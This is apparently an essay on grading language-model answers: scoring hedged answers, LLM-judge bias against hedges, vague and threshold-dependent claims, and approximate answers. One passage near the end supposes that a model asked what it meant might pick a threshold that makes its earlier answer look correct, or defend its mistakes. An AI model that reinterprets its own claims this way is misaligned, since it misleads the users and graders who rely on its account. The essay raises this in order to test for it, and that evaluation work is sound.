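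o3 is more accurate than GPT-5 on FACTS, but GPT-5 scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.13 points, which corresponds to a target of roughly 0.11. It is hard to find a practical use in which a false answer does less harm than that, so o3's higher accuracy is a weak reason to prefer it.

Confidence targets still don't score hedges. A wrong answer loses the same 3 points whether the model says "I think it's X" or "It's X". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also signal doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question, but their proposal covers only the decision whether to answer. They also note that exact probabilities can sound absurd in conversation, as when someone claims to be "1/365 certain" of a person's birthday.

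### Scoring the hedge as a probability

An evaluator can score the hedge itself by converting it into a probability *q* and applying a proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if a model gets its best average score by reporting its real chance *p* of being right. The Brier score is proper because its average penalty grows with the square of the gap between *q* and *p*.

The Brier score has a loophole when a model chooses its own answers. A model could name a city it knows to be wrong, add "almost certainly not", and receive almost no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by combining the Brier score with a mark for correctness. They used the combination to train models that state a numerical confidence with each answer, and report that it improved both accuracy and calibration. The score is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier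 penalty:

right: 1 − (1 − *q*)²  wrong: −*q*².

A model that reports its true chance *p* of being correct scores *p*² on average, so it scores best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its confidence accurately.

The same formula works for hedges if a dictionary is used to assign each one a value of *q*. Suppose a plain statement counts as 1.00, "I think" as 0.65 and "possibly" as 0.40, and a model has a 60% chance of being right. The plain statement scores 0.20 on average, "possibly" 0.32 and "I think" 0.36. With a confidence target of 0.75, each of the three wordings would score −0.60 on average.

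With three wordings to choose from, the model scores best by using the one whose value is closest to its actual chance of being right. It should write "possibly" when that chance is below 0.525, "I think" when it is between 0.525 and 0.825, and a plain statement when it is above 0.825.

This score is closely related to confidence targets. If the evaluator multiplies the marks by 1 − *t*, a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, and the model should still answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. Suppose an answer hedged at *q* counts as given for every target below *q* and as withheld for every target above it. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, a right answer then earns *q* − *q*²/2 and a wrong one loses *q*²/2, exactly half the marks in the combined score. The combined score therefore tests the wording at every level of risk, rather than testing only the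 decision to answer at one level.

Confidence targets have some practical advantages. They need no dictionary, and the evaluator can choose a target that reflects how harmful an error would be. The combined score depends on what the evaluator takes "I think" to mean, so a model trained on it would learn the evaluator's dictionary, which may differ from its readers'. Like the Brier score, the combined score also improves when a model simply knows more.

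### When a language model does the marking

All these rules assume that the marker, which in large tests is usually an LLM judge, can separate a hedge from the claim it qualifies. Lin and colleagues trained an early judge for TruthfulQA, a version of GPT-3 that predicted people's verdicts. It matched those verdicts on 88–96% of answers from GPT-3 models with the ordinary prompt, but it tended to misclassify qualified answers. For example, it wrongly marked as false an answer saying that the effect of swallowing powdered glass depends on the size of the particles.

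*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this weakness with a benchmark called EMBER. Its question-answering part uses 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added a confident phrase, such as "I am confident that", to one copy of each answer and a doubtful one, such as "I'm not sure, but", to another. People then checked and edited the results. The judges saw the question, the reference answer and one version of the answer, and decided whether it was correct. Since the added words didn't change which answer the model gave, the verdict should have stayed the same.

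The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human marks on GPT-4's answers, 844 of which were right and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
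| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Adding a hedge to right answers lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of them by 19 percentage points. GPT-4o also rejected more wrong answers when they were hedged, but that doesn't mean it judged better, because a stronger tendency to answer "incorrect" would produce both changes. GPT-4 Turbo moved slightly in the other direction. Expressions of confidence had much smaller effects, lowering GPT-4o's acceptance of right answers by only 1.5 points.

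In a second task, judges chose the better of two answers to an instruction. As a judge, GPT-4o picked the correct answer 93.3% of the time when neither answer was hedged and 88.3% when only the correct one was. The effect was larger when Llama-3-70B compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama-3-70B chose GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time in their original form but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges.

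Human judges were almost as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain ones (87.3%), a difference of one verdict in 300. Nine people marked versions of the same 100 answers, with three people for each version. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of a few points, but a drop as large as GPT-4o's would probably have shown up. The judges agreed with each other somewhat less on hedged answers (kappa 0.68) than on plain ones (0.79).

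Some of the judges' errors may come from the instructions. One hedged answer in EMBER begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names a character and an actor. A judge that can choose only "correct" or "incorrect" has no rule for an answer that sounds like a refusal but gives a name. The instructions in SimpleQA Verified settle such cases. Other prompts helped some judges in EMBER, but none removed the problem.

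A biased judge can also make useless hedges look informative. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and adds hedges at random. A judge with GPT-4o's error rates from the table would mark about 78% of the plain answers as correct, but only 61% of the hedged ones. An evaluator would conclude that hedged answers are much less reliable, but the judge causes the whole difference. A fitted dictionary of hedges or a measure of discrimination such as AUROC would have the same error. The simplest remedy is to remove the shields, but not the approximators, before the judge sees the answer.

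### Judges from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have directly repeated EMBER with current judges. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of judges that gather their own evidence, still cites EMBER when it lists the penalty for hedging among known biases.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) may be the nearest thing to a retest. It measures how susceptible judges are to twelve biases, where a lower score is better. One of these, labelled "Assert.", presumably concerns assertive wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 35.3 on it, while four models from 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi-K2, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1) score between 5.9 and 11.6. This suggests that newer judges are less influenced by how confident an answer sounds, though the test may not use the same kind of hedges as EMBER.

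Other features of an answer's wording can still mislead new judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had seven LLM judges, five of them from 2026, and eight typed decision models choose the better of two answers. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Emotional tone affected the typed decision models most. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The 2026 LLM judges were less biased overall, but the same prompts misled both kinds of judge. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test hedges. Both answers in each pair had originally reached the right result and differed mainly in clarity, so tone could influence the choice more than it would when a judge checks a name against an answer key.

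Lukassen and colleagues' method is a good way for evaluators to test their own judge. They send the judge the same prompt twice to see how often its verdict changes by chance, then subtract that rate from the rate at which verdicts change when the wording is altered. If hedging changes 12 verdicts in 100 and repetition alone changes 4, hedging accounts for about 8 of the changes. The subtraction matters even for strong judges. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, found that nine leading models changed 2–9% of their verdicts after trivial changes, such as adding a random string of characters to the instructions. The study deliberately used difficult cases, so the rate may be lower on simple factual questions.

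### Five answers marked step by step

An evaluator who wants to measure both knowledge and hedging can mark each answer in four steps:

1. Find the part that answers the question. Ignore routine disclaimers, and ignore background information unless it contradicts the answer.
2. Decide whether the answer commits to one candidate. If it doesn't, record it as non-committal and give it no points.
3. Remove any shields and mark the remaining claim against the answer key or the accepted range.
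4. Look up the removed hedge in a dictionary chosen before the test, and calculate the combined score.

The table applies these steps to five answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The dictionary assigns 1.00 to a plain statement, 0.65 to "I think" and 0.40 to "possibly". The confidence target is 0.75.

| Answer | Truthful? | Grade | Points with target | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
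| "It's Canberra." | yes | correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| "I think it's Canberra." | yes | correct | 1 | 0.88 |
| "It's Sydney." | no | incorrect | −3 | −1.00 |
| "Possibly Sydney." | no | incorrect | −3 | −0.16 |
| "It's either Sydney or Canberra." | yes | not attempted | 0 | 0.00 |

Only the combined score distinguishes between hedged and unhedged answers that name the same city. Hedging on "Canberra" lowers the score by 0.35², or about 0.12 points. Hedging on "Sydney" raises it by 0.84, because the penalty falls from 1.00² to 0.40². On average, hedging in this way would lower the model's score if it had a high chance of being right and raise it if that chance were low.

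"It's either Sydney or Canberra" is true and narrows the choice, so a user may well find it more helpful than "I don't know". It still gets no points, because the user would have to find out which city is right. If the model had added "more likely Canberra", it would have committed to an answer and been graded "correct". The evaluator would then need a dictionary value for "more likely", which can't be lower than 0.50 when there are only two candidates.

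## Judging claims that depend on a threshold or on context

A grader can look up the capital of Australia and mark an answer right or wrong. "Most patients recover quickly" and "This is expensive" are harder to mark, because a grader who has all the figures may still be unsure whether the words fit them. The grader has to work out what to compare the figures with, and then check how much the verdict depends on where the threshold is set.

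### Scale, comparison class and thresholds

The grader first identifies the scale. For "expensive" this is usually the price, but a £50 printer that needs a £40 cartridge every month is cheap to buy and expensive to run, so the grader must decide which cost the claim is about. The grader then identifies the comparison class. A £30 bottle of wine may cost more than almost anything on a supermarket shelf and less than anything on a restaurant's list. The user's question often shows which comparison matters.

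The grader then needs a range of plausible thresholds. If supermarket shoppers start to call wine expensive somewhere between £12 and £25, it is true that a £30 bottle is expensive and false that an £8 bottle is, whichever threshold in that range the grader uses. The choice matters only for a bottle priced within the range.

"Most patients recover quickly" contains two vague words, "most" and "quickly". Suppose a trial found that 58% of patients recovered within a week, and the grader asks ten raters to count a week as quick. Five raters take "most" to mean more than 50%, three take it to mean more than 60%, and two take it to mean more than 70%. Only the first five accept the claim. If the trial had found 65%, eight would have accepted it, and at 75% all ten would have.

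"Quickly" may matter even more. The table shows what happens if the same trial also recorded recoveries after five and ten days.

| "Quickly" means within | Patients recovered | Raters who accept "most" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 44% | 0 of 10 |
| 7 days | 58% | 5 of 10 |
| 10 days | 72% | 10 of 10 |

Changing the cutoff for "quickly" by a few days takes the claim from no support to full support, so the grader should first decide how many days count as quick. That depends on the illness, since a week is a fast recovery from pneumonia but not from a cold.

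Raters should state their thresholds before they see the trial's result. Otherwise, someone who likes the drug might pick a threshold that it passes. Raters can also rate particular cases, as Kenneweg and colleagues had participants do for words such as "recently". Participants read, for example, that Tom's birthday was one day ago, and rated the statement that he had his birthday recently. Each event appeared with seven different lengths of time. For events one month ago, the model fitted to these ratings gives "recently" a score of about 0.5 for a birthday, 0.8 for a marriage and almost zero for brushing one's teeth.

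An average rating of 0.5 could mean that half the participants fully accept the word and half reject it, or that everyone finds it a middling fit. The grader should therefore keep the individual ratings as well as the average.

### Half the raters or a half chance

The 0.5 in the trial example reflects disagreement about the word "most", not the probability that the claim is true. The raters all know that 58% of the patients recovered within a week. Suppose instead that all ten raters take "most" to mean more than 50%, but a second drug has had only one small trial, whose results make recovery rates of 45% and 65% equally likely. The claim that most patients recover within a week then has a 0.5 probability of being true, and a larger trial would settle it. A larger trial of the first drug wouldn't resolve the disagreement about "most", but a writer could avoid it by replacing "most" with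 "58% of".

Some simple mathematics shows what a single score hides. Let *A*(*r*) be the share of raters who would accept the claim if the recovery rate were *r*. The merged score *S* is the average of *A*(*r*) over the rates that the evidence allows, weighted by their probabilities. The uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen rater would accept the claim, if that rater knew the true rate, is *S*(1 − *S*), and it has two parts:

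*S*(1 − *S*) = average of *A*(*r*)(1 − *A*(*r*)) + variance of *A*(*r*).

The average measures disagreement about the word, and the variance measures ignorance of the facts.

| Situation | Merged score | Part due to the word | Part due to the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate known to be 58%, raters split over "most" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rate either 45% or 65%, raters agree on more than 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
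| Rate 45%, 58% or 75% (chances 25%, 50%, 25%), raters split | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

All three situations have the same merged score but call for different responses. TruthfulQA's truth score has the same weakness because it puts hedged answers and "mostly true" answers on one scale.

Merging can also teach a model to express doubt when the data are clear. Suppose a developer treats the 0.5 for the first drug as the claim's truth value and applies the Brier penalty. A plain "Most patients recover within a week" gets a penalty of (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25, while wording that conveys a confidence of 0.5 gets none. The model would learn to write "It's a toss-up whether most patients recover", and a reader would wrongly conclude that the trial data were poor.

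### What theories of vagueness imply for a borderline case

The main theories of vagueness lead to the same mark in clear cases, such as when 45% of patients recover and none of the ten raters accepts "most", or when 75% recover and all of them accept it. If 58% recover, the theories lead to different marks.

A grader who accepts the philosopher Timothy Williamson's epistemic theory of vagueness can record a probability that 58% lies above the exact but unknown boundary of "most". The raters' thresholds might be evidence of where that boundary lies, but only if their judgements track it. The theory makes the merged score easier to defend, because both parts of the score then represent ignorance. The two parts are still worth separating, since medical research can reduce only one of them.

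Under Kit Fine's supervaluationism, the claim at 58% is neither true nor false, because it holds on some admissible thresholds and fails on others. The grader records it as borderline and gives no mark. Kenneweg and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't specify where boundaries lie, which makes it hard to decide which thresholds are admissible. If the grader admits the threshold of a single rater who insists on 90%, even the claim about a drug with a 75% recovery rate becomes borderline. A practical rule, chosen before the test, is to ignore thresholds that hardly anyone uses.

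Theories that allow degrees of truth suggest partial credit, perhaps 0.5 for the claim at 58%. This works for simple claims but can go badly wrong for combined ones. Suppose 58% of patients recover on drug A and 55% on drug B, and a model writes, "Most patients recover on B, but not on A." No rater could accept this, because any threshold low enough for 55% is also low enough for 58%. But if half of the raters accept "most" for B and half deny it for A, each part of the claim scores 0.5. Standard fuzzy logic gives a combined claim like this the lower of its parts' scores, so the whole claim also gets 0.5. A grader can avoid this error by testing the whole claim at each threshold instead of combining scores for its parts.

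Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman model how a listener infers the threshold for a word like "expensive" from context. The listener assumes that the speaker chose the word because it is informative. If "expensive" applied to any coffee over £1, it would be true of nearly every coffee, and the listener would learn almost nothing from it. If it applied only above £20, it would almost never be true. So the listener settles on thresholds towards the upper end of the usual prices. A grader can apply this by asking what the model's readers already know. Readers who know that an illness normally lasts three weeks will accept a one-week recovery as quick. The method still yields a range of likely thresholds, so some cases remain borderline.

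Fine's three verdicts seem the most useful for routine grading. A claim that is true at every plausible threshold is also true, or very nearly true, on the other theories, so the grader doesn't have to choose between them. For borderline claims, the grader can separately report the share of raters who accept the wording.

### Whether "tall" means anything when a model writes it

Some philosophers would object that there is no right threshold to look for, because a language model doesn't mean anything by its words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for this view on the grounds that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

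Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a babysitter, Sita, who says that five-year-old Malik "is quite tall". He is 130 cm, and the average for boys his age is between 102 and 109 cm. Her statement is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. They argue that Sita's intention determines the comparison class, but that nothing determines it when a model produces the same sentence, so there is no fact about which claim the sentence expresses. They set aside cases in which the model relies on the user's prompt. Those cases probably make up a good deal of ordinary use, because a user who asks about a five-year-old's height has already supplied the comparison class.

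The argument goes beyond words like "tall". "Boot" means footwear in Canadian English but can also mean the trunk of a car in British English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. The sounds and letters of any word could have had other meanings, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that no word has a meaning without such intentions.

They base their case that models lack such intentions on how models work. A model processes numbered fragments of text and learns to predict the next fragment, and the same kind of program can process brain scans or proteins. They add that a model represents "bat" with the same list of numbers whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. That is true only at the first stage of processing. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain that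 current models then adjust the numbers for each occurrence of a word according to the surrounding words. A model can therefore distinguish the two kinds of bat, though this doesn't show that it intends to refer to either.

A different reply is that a word's history can fix its reference. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false sentence crediting him with another man's proof. If the student repeats it, he says something false about Peano, because his use of the name traces back through other people's uses to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that a model that learned the name from the same text might refer to Peano in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a speaker must at least intend to use a name as others do. They quote the philosopher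 Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about names, the history of how people have used "tall" can connect the word with height but doesn't determine a comparison class, because people have called toddlers, basketball players and buildings tall. They accept in a note that a model's words may refer less determinately than a person's, because the model learns from so many communities.

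Stone and Stojnić reject the premise about intentions. In their example, Dr. X points at a hospital room and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." His watch has stopped and the patients have swapped rooms, so the nurse gives the medicine to the wrong patient at the wrong time, but can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. The sentence meant something different from what the doctor had in mind. Similarly, someone who means to say "racket" but says "bat" by mistake has still used the word "bat." Stone and Stojnić conclude that a sentence has meaning if it uses conventional forms with the right kind of history and fits into a conversation, whatever its producer intended.

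This is a strong reply to the claim that everything a model writes is meaningless, but it is less decisive for "tall". The doctor's pointing and the time he spoke settle which room and hour the sentence is about, but a conversation may contain nothing that settles a comparison class. The model's sentence may then have no determinate meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also raises this milder worry.

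Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people can keep reading what models write, giving the text an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. They recommend choosing the reading that the reader can expect to learn the most from, which usually rules out readings that make the text obviously false. This may be good advice for readers, but it would make a grader too generous. The grader could accept "most" at 51% and "expensive" for any item that costs more than something else. The grader should instead decide how to read the claim before looking up the facts, based on the question and what the likely readers would understand. The mark then shows whether the answer would mislead those readers, which matters whether or not the model's text has real meaning.

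### How one model turned vague words into numbers

When a model acts on a vague instruction, it has to choose a number, and researchers can compare the numbers it chooses for different words. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically". The model had to divide a group of architects' working time among three tasks. One prompt might ask for "slightly" more time on innovation. Tabach ran each prompt 30 times at each of two temperatures, for 6,620 runs in total, including a few checks with exact numbers. The results below are for a temperature of zero.

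When the prompt didn't mention the current share, the ten words produced only five different median shares. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, and "drastically" and "dramatically" to 70%. "Moderately" led to 45%, less than "slightly". Tabach suggests the model may have read the word as an instruction to keep things moderate. The 50% median is harder to interpret because the model had no current share from which to calculate a slight increase.

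In other runs, the prompt gave the current share. When it was 0% or 5%, the stronger words led to a new share about 40 points higher than the weaker words. At 50%, the difference was only 5 points, and at 75%, all ten words led to 80%. At 89%, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs; the weaker words always led to a small adjustment, while several of the stronger ones led to no change.

Tabach reports that the starting share accounted for about ten times as much of the variation in the model's choices as the word did (0.782 against 0.079 on a rank-based measure). That comparison may exaggerate the effect of context, because the main measure is the final share, which would depend heavily on the starting share even if each word always added the same number of points. The shrinking difference between weak and strong words is better evidence that context changed how the model interpreted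 them.

A change with context isn't necessarily a mistake, since people also use "recently" for different lengths of time after different events. Tabach didn't test people, and the ranking of the ten words was the researcher's own, so the study can't show that the model's numbers differ from those a person would choose. It does show that replacing "slightly" with "somewhat" in an instruction may have no effect. The results cover one model, one task, and only words that the model read. When a model writes that sales rose "slightly", a grader still has to find out what increase it is describing.

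### Vague words in the grader's own instructions

The instructions for a human grader or an LLM judge often contain vague words too, such as "harmful" or "significant". "Significant" is also ambiguous. A very large trial might find a statistically significant two-hour improvement in recovery time, but few patients would call that significant in the everyday sense.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on a single reading of a vague word such as "harmful". One risk is that borderline cases disappear. A judge that can answer only "harmful" or "not harmful" has to put every borderline answer on one side, and the final score no longer shows that there were any. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite evidence that models use incompatible definitions of "hate speech" when they moderate content, so choosing a judge can mean choosing a definition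 without realising it.

The choice of threshold for "harmful" can change which model looks safer. Suppose two judges apply different but equally reasonable thresholds to 100 answers from each of two models.

| Model | Clearly harmful | Borderline | Flagged by a strict judge | Flagged by a lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

A strict judge can count more harmful responses from model A than from model B while a lenient judge counts fewer, without either judge making a mistake. An evaluator who publishes both judges' counts shows that the ranking depends on the threshold.

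The simplest remedy is to add a third label for borderline cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar practice in qualitative research, where researchers sorting interview material into themes may put awkward passages in a temporary "miscellaneous" group. When they return to these passages, they often revise the themes. An LLM judge could mark an answer as borderline and state which reading of "harmful" would change the verdict, so that people can decide. More specific instructions also help, since "an error that would change the dose" is less open to interpretation than "a significant error".

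Evaluators should also reword the instructions and see whether the verdicts change. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a critique of using language models to interpret law, found that the experimental results offered to support the practice were brittle and often arbitrary. It distinguishes whether a method is reliable from whether it measures what it is supposed to. A judge could pass the rewording test by applying the same odd threshold every time, so evaluators also need to compare its verdicts on borderline cases with people's.

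### Negligent falsehoods

A rule against false statements also needs thresholds. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes holding AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. An evaluator can apply this standard without knowing whether the system believes what it says.

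"Unacceptably likely" is vague, and Evans and colleagues expect the threshold to vary with context and change as AI improves. Even a statement that is more likely true than false could fail if its wording suggests far more confidence than it deserves. Deciding what was feasible also requires a threshold. In their example, an AI system selling hats claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim could count as negligent if almost all other AI systems in the same business would have described the hats much more truthfully.

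Another of their proposals replaces these judgements with numbers. Evaluators give each statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1. The score can be the probability that a precise claim is true, but for a vague claim it represents accuracy in a looser sense. A set of AI systems, trained to predict the evaluators' scores, serves as a benchmark of what a system could have known. A statement is negligent only if the evaluators' score and the benchmark's predicted score both fall below a fixed cut-off. If the evaluators score a statement low but the benchmark predicts a high score, the error was probably too hard to recognise, and the system isn't at fault.

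For ambiguous statements, Evans and colleagues score each interpretation and weight the score by how likely listeners are to understand the statement that way. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest, but false if it means largest by volume. If 90% of listeners think of height, the statement scores 0.9.

For claims that depend on a threshold, this weighting has the same problem as any merged score, because it treats vague wording and doubt about the facts alike. Suppose 58% of patients recover within a week, and half of readers would accept calling that "most". The claim "Most patients recover within a week" then scores 0.5, the same as a precise claim with an even chance of being false. With a cut-off of 0.6, it would count as negligent if the benchmark also scored it low, even though the model got the facts right. It would be fairer to choose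 one reading first and then ask how likely the claim is to be false on that reading. A grader could count the claim as negligent only if it fails on every plausible reading.

The scores also need care when an evaluator averages them over many statements, because a large number of half-truths could outweigh a clear lie. Evans and colleagues suggest measuring the severity of each falsehood as

(1 − accuracy)*ᵃ*,

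where a higher value of *a* gives more weight to the worst falsehoods. When *a* is 1, two statements with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one complete falsehood. When *a* is 3, each of them counts as 0.125, so it takes eight to equal one complete falsehood.

### Asking what the claim meant

A user can often remove the vagueness by asking another question. Evans and colleagues recommend follow-up questions to detect misleading answers, a method they call "truthfulness amplification". For example, a user might ask whether a day of independent research would significantly change their mind. "Significantly" is also vague, so when a claim depends on a threshold or on context, it is better to ask for the missing number or comparison, as in "What share of patients do you count as most?" or "Expensive compared with what?"

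If the model's reply defines the claim as "more than half of patients within a week", the claim is true at 58%, but it is false if the reply sets the threshold at two thirds or more. With either definition, the grader can check the claim without a panel of raters.

When a grader asks a model what it meant by "most," the reply may not reveal its original meaning. Evans and colleagues note that, without reliable tools for examining a system's internal workings, evaluators have only indirect evidence about statements a system makes about itself. The model might choose a threshold that makes its earlier answer correct. The grader can test for this by repeating the question in separate conversations, telling the model in some that 58% of patients recovered and in others that 72% did. If its threshold for "most" rises or falls with the recovery rate, the model is adjusting its definition to fit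 the figure it was given.

Evans and colleagues would also use follow-up questions to check that a system doesn't defend its mistakes. If its answers to related questions contradict its original claim, it should withdraw the claim.

A clarification helps only the users who ask for one. Suppose a model says that most patients recover and, when asked, explains that "most" meant more than half, but eight out of ten readers took it to mean more than 70%. If the recovery rate is 58%, the clarified claim is true, but the original answer misled most of the people who read nothing else. The grader should therefore judge the original answer by the readers' thresholds and the clarified claim by the model's.

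## Judging approximate and imprecise answers

If 77 people came to a party, "There were 77 guests" is true and "There were 70 guests" is false. But a guest who only glanced round the room can't honestly give an exact number, so "around 70" or "between 60 and 80" may better report what they know. Language models are often in the same position with dates and quantities. A grader who accepts only exact answers encourages models to guess, but one who accepts every true answer gives full marks to uninformative answers like "fewer than a million guests".

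### How "around 20" can be more informative than an interval

Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, imagine a guest who is certain that between 40 and 100 people came, thinks 70 is the most likely number, and sees an 80% chance that the number was between 60 and 80. "Between 40 and 100" is safe but doesn't show which numbers the guest thinks are likely. "Between 60 and 80" is more informative but has a one in five chance of being false. "Around 70" conveys that numbers near 70 are more likely, without ruling out 85.

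They explain how a listener can learn this from the word. "Around 20" means within some tolerance of 20, but the listener doesn't know which tolerance the speaker has in mind. A number close to 20 falls within almost any tolerance, and a distant one falls only within a large tolerance. After hearing "around 20", the listener's probability for a number *k* is therefore proportional to

P(*k*) × P(tolerance ≥ |*k* − 20|),

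where P(*k*) is the probability the listener gave to *k* beforehand.

Suppose the listener starts with equal probability on each number and thinks tolerances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely. All six tolerances include 20, five include 19, and only one includes 15. The counts for all the numbers from 15 to 25 add up to 36.

| Number | After "around 20" | After "between 15 and 25" |
|---|---|---|
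| 20 | 6/36 (16.7%) | 1/11 (9.1%) |
| 19 and 21, each | 5/36 (13.9%) | 1/11 (9.1%) |
| 18 and 22, each | 4/36 (11.1%) | 1/11 (9.1%) |
| 17 and 23, each | 3/36 (8.3%) | 1/11 (9.1%) |
| 16 and 24, each | 2/36 (5.6%) | 1/11 (9.1%) |
| 15 and 25, each | 1/36 (2.8%) | 1/11 (9.1%) |

"Around 20" and "between 15 and 25" allow the same eleven whole numbers, but only "around 20" suggests that the middle ones are more likely. The listener is better off hearing "around 20" if the true number is from 18 to 22, and better off hearing the interval otherwise. A speaker should therefore say "around 20" if they think the middle numbers are more likely, and give the interval if they think all eleven are equally likely.

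To compare phrases, Égré and colleagues measure how far the listener's probabilities *q* end up from the speaker's probabilities *p*:

D = Σ *p*(*k*) ln(*p*(*k*)/*q*(*k*)).

D measures how far the listener's probabilities are from the speaker's, and it is zero if they match. In one example, the number lies between 0 and 8, and the speaker gives 64% to 4, 16% each to 3 and 5, and 1% each to 1, 2, 6 and 7. D is 0.89 if the speaker says "between 1 and 7" and 0.65 if the speaker says "around 4". So "around 4" brings the listener closer to the speaker's view, even though it leaves some probability on 0 and 8, which the speaker has ruled out.

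### Assumptions and objections

The listener can start with unequal probabilities. If the listener at first thought 15 twice as likely as 20, hearing "around 20" would make 20 three times as likely as 15, while hearing "between 15 and 25" would still leave 15 twice as likely as 20. The argument assumes that the tolerance doesn't depend on the true number and that speaker and listener start with the same probabilities, though Égré and colleagues accept that people's starting beliefs usually differ.

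Their account also assumes that the speaker is unsure. But a teacher may say "around 20 children" came to class while knowing that it was 19, not 20. This seems to happen only with round numbers, since "around 18 children" would suggest that the teacher was unsure. A grader should therefore be careful about taking "around 1960" to mean that the model thought 1960 was the most likely year.

Whether "around" can beat every interval depends on the measure. D is infinite if a phrase excludes any number that the speaker thinks possible, however unlikely. In the example, this rules out "between 3 and 5", although the speaker thinks it has a 96% chance of being true. If we instead add up the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, "between 3 and 5" is closer to the speaker's view (0.15) than "around 4" is (0.23). The example therefore shows that "around 4" beats every interval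 the speaker is certain of, but it may not beat one that has a small chance of being false.

A speaker could also say, "I'm 80% confident that there were between 60 and 80 guests." Égré and colleagues object that this is complicated to say and forces speakers to describe their own state of mind. The objection is weaker for a language model, which can easily write a percentage. But the percentage is useful only if well calibrated.

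One theoretical objection comes from Lipman, who proved in 2009 that vague language can't do better than precise language when the speaker knows the facts and wants the same outcome as the listener. Égré and colleagues are not sure how his result relates to theirs, partly because he defines vagueness differently. In a standard rival model of conversation, the speaker's choice of phrase depends only on which numbers seem possible, not on which seem likelier. The example from Égré and colleagues shows that "around" can be the best choice under certain assumptions, but only experiments can show whether real listeners draw the predicted conclusions.

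### The same choice for a language model

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a person's birth year being 1961, and 0.2 each to 1960 and 1962. If these probabilities are well calibrated, "1961" is right half the time and "1960 to 1962" is right 90% of the time. With a confidence target of 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, so "1961" scores −1 on average, "I don't know" scores 0 and "1960 to 1962" scores 0.6. A grader who accepts ranges therefore gives the model a better option than guessing a single year or saying "I don't know".

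"Around 1961" may be an even better report. Suppose the model splits the remaining 0.1 probability equally between 1959 and 1963, and a reader thinks "around" is equally likely to mean within 0, 1 or 2 years.

| Year | Model's probability | Reader's, after "around 1961" | Reader's, after "1959 to 1963" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 1960 and 1962, each | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1959 and 1963, each | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

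D is 0.08 for "around 1961" and 0.32 for "1959 to 1963", but "around 1961" is harder to mark because it has no clear limits. A grader can ask readers how much error they would expect the phrase to allow, then score the probability it gives to the true year. A fixed margin, like the accepted ranges in SimpleQA Verified, is simpler, but it treats an answer that is one year out the same as an exact one. The model could also write, "Probably 1961, and almost certainly between 1960 and 1962," which contains two claims that the grader can score separately.

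### Answers at several levels of detail

Most question sets list correct answers at only one level of detail. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born and got three different dates, all in 1958. Only the year was right, so an ordinary grader would mark all three answers wrong and give no credit for the year.

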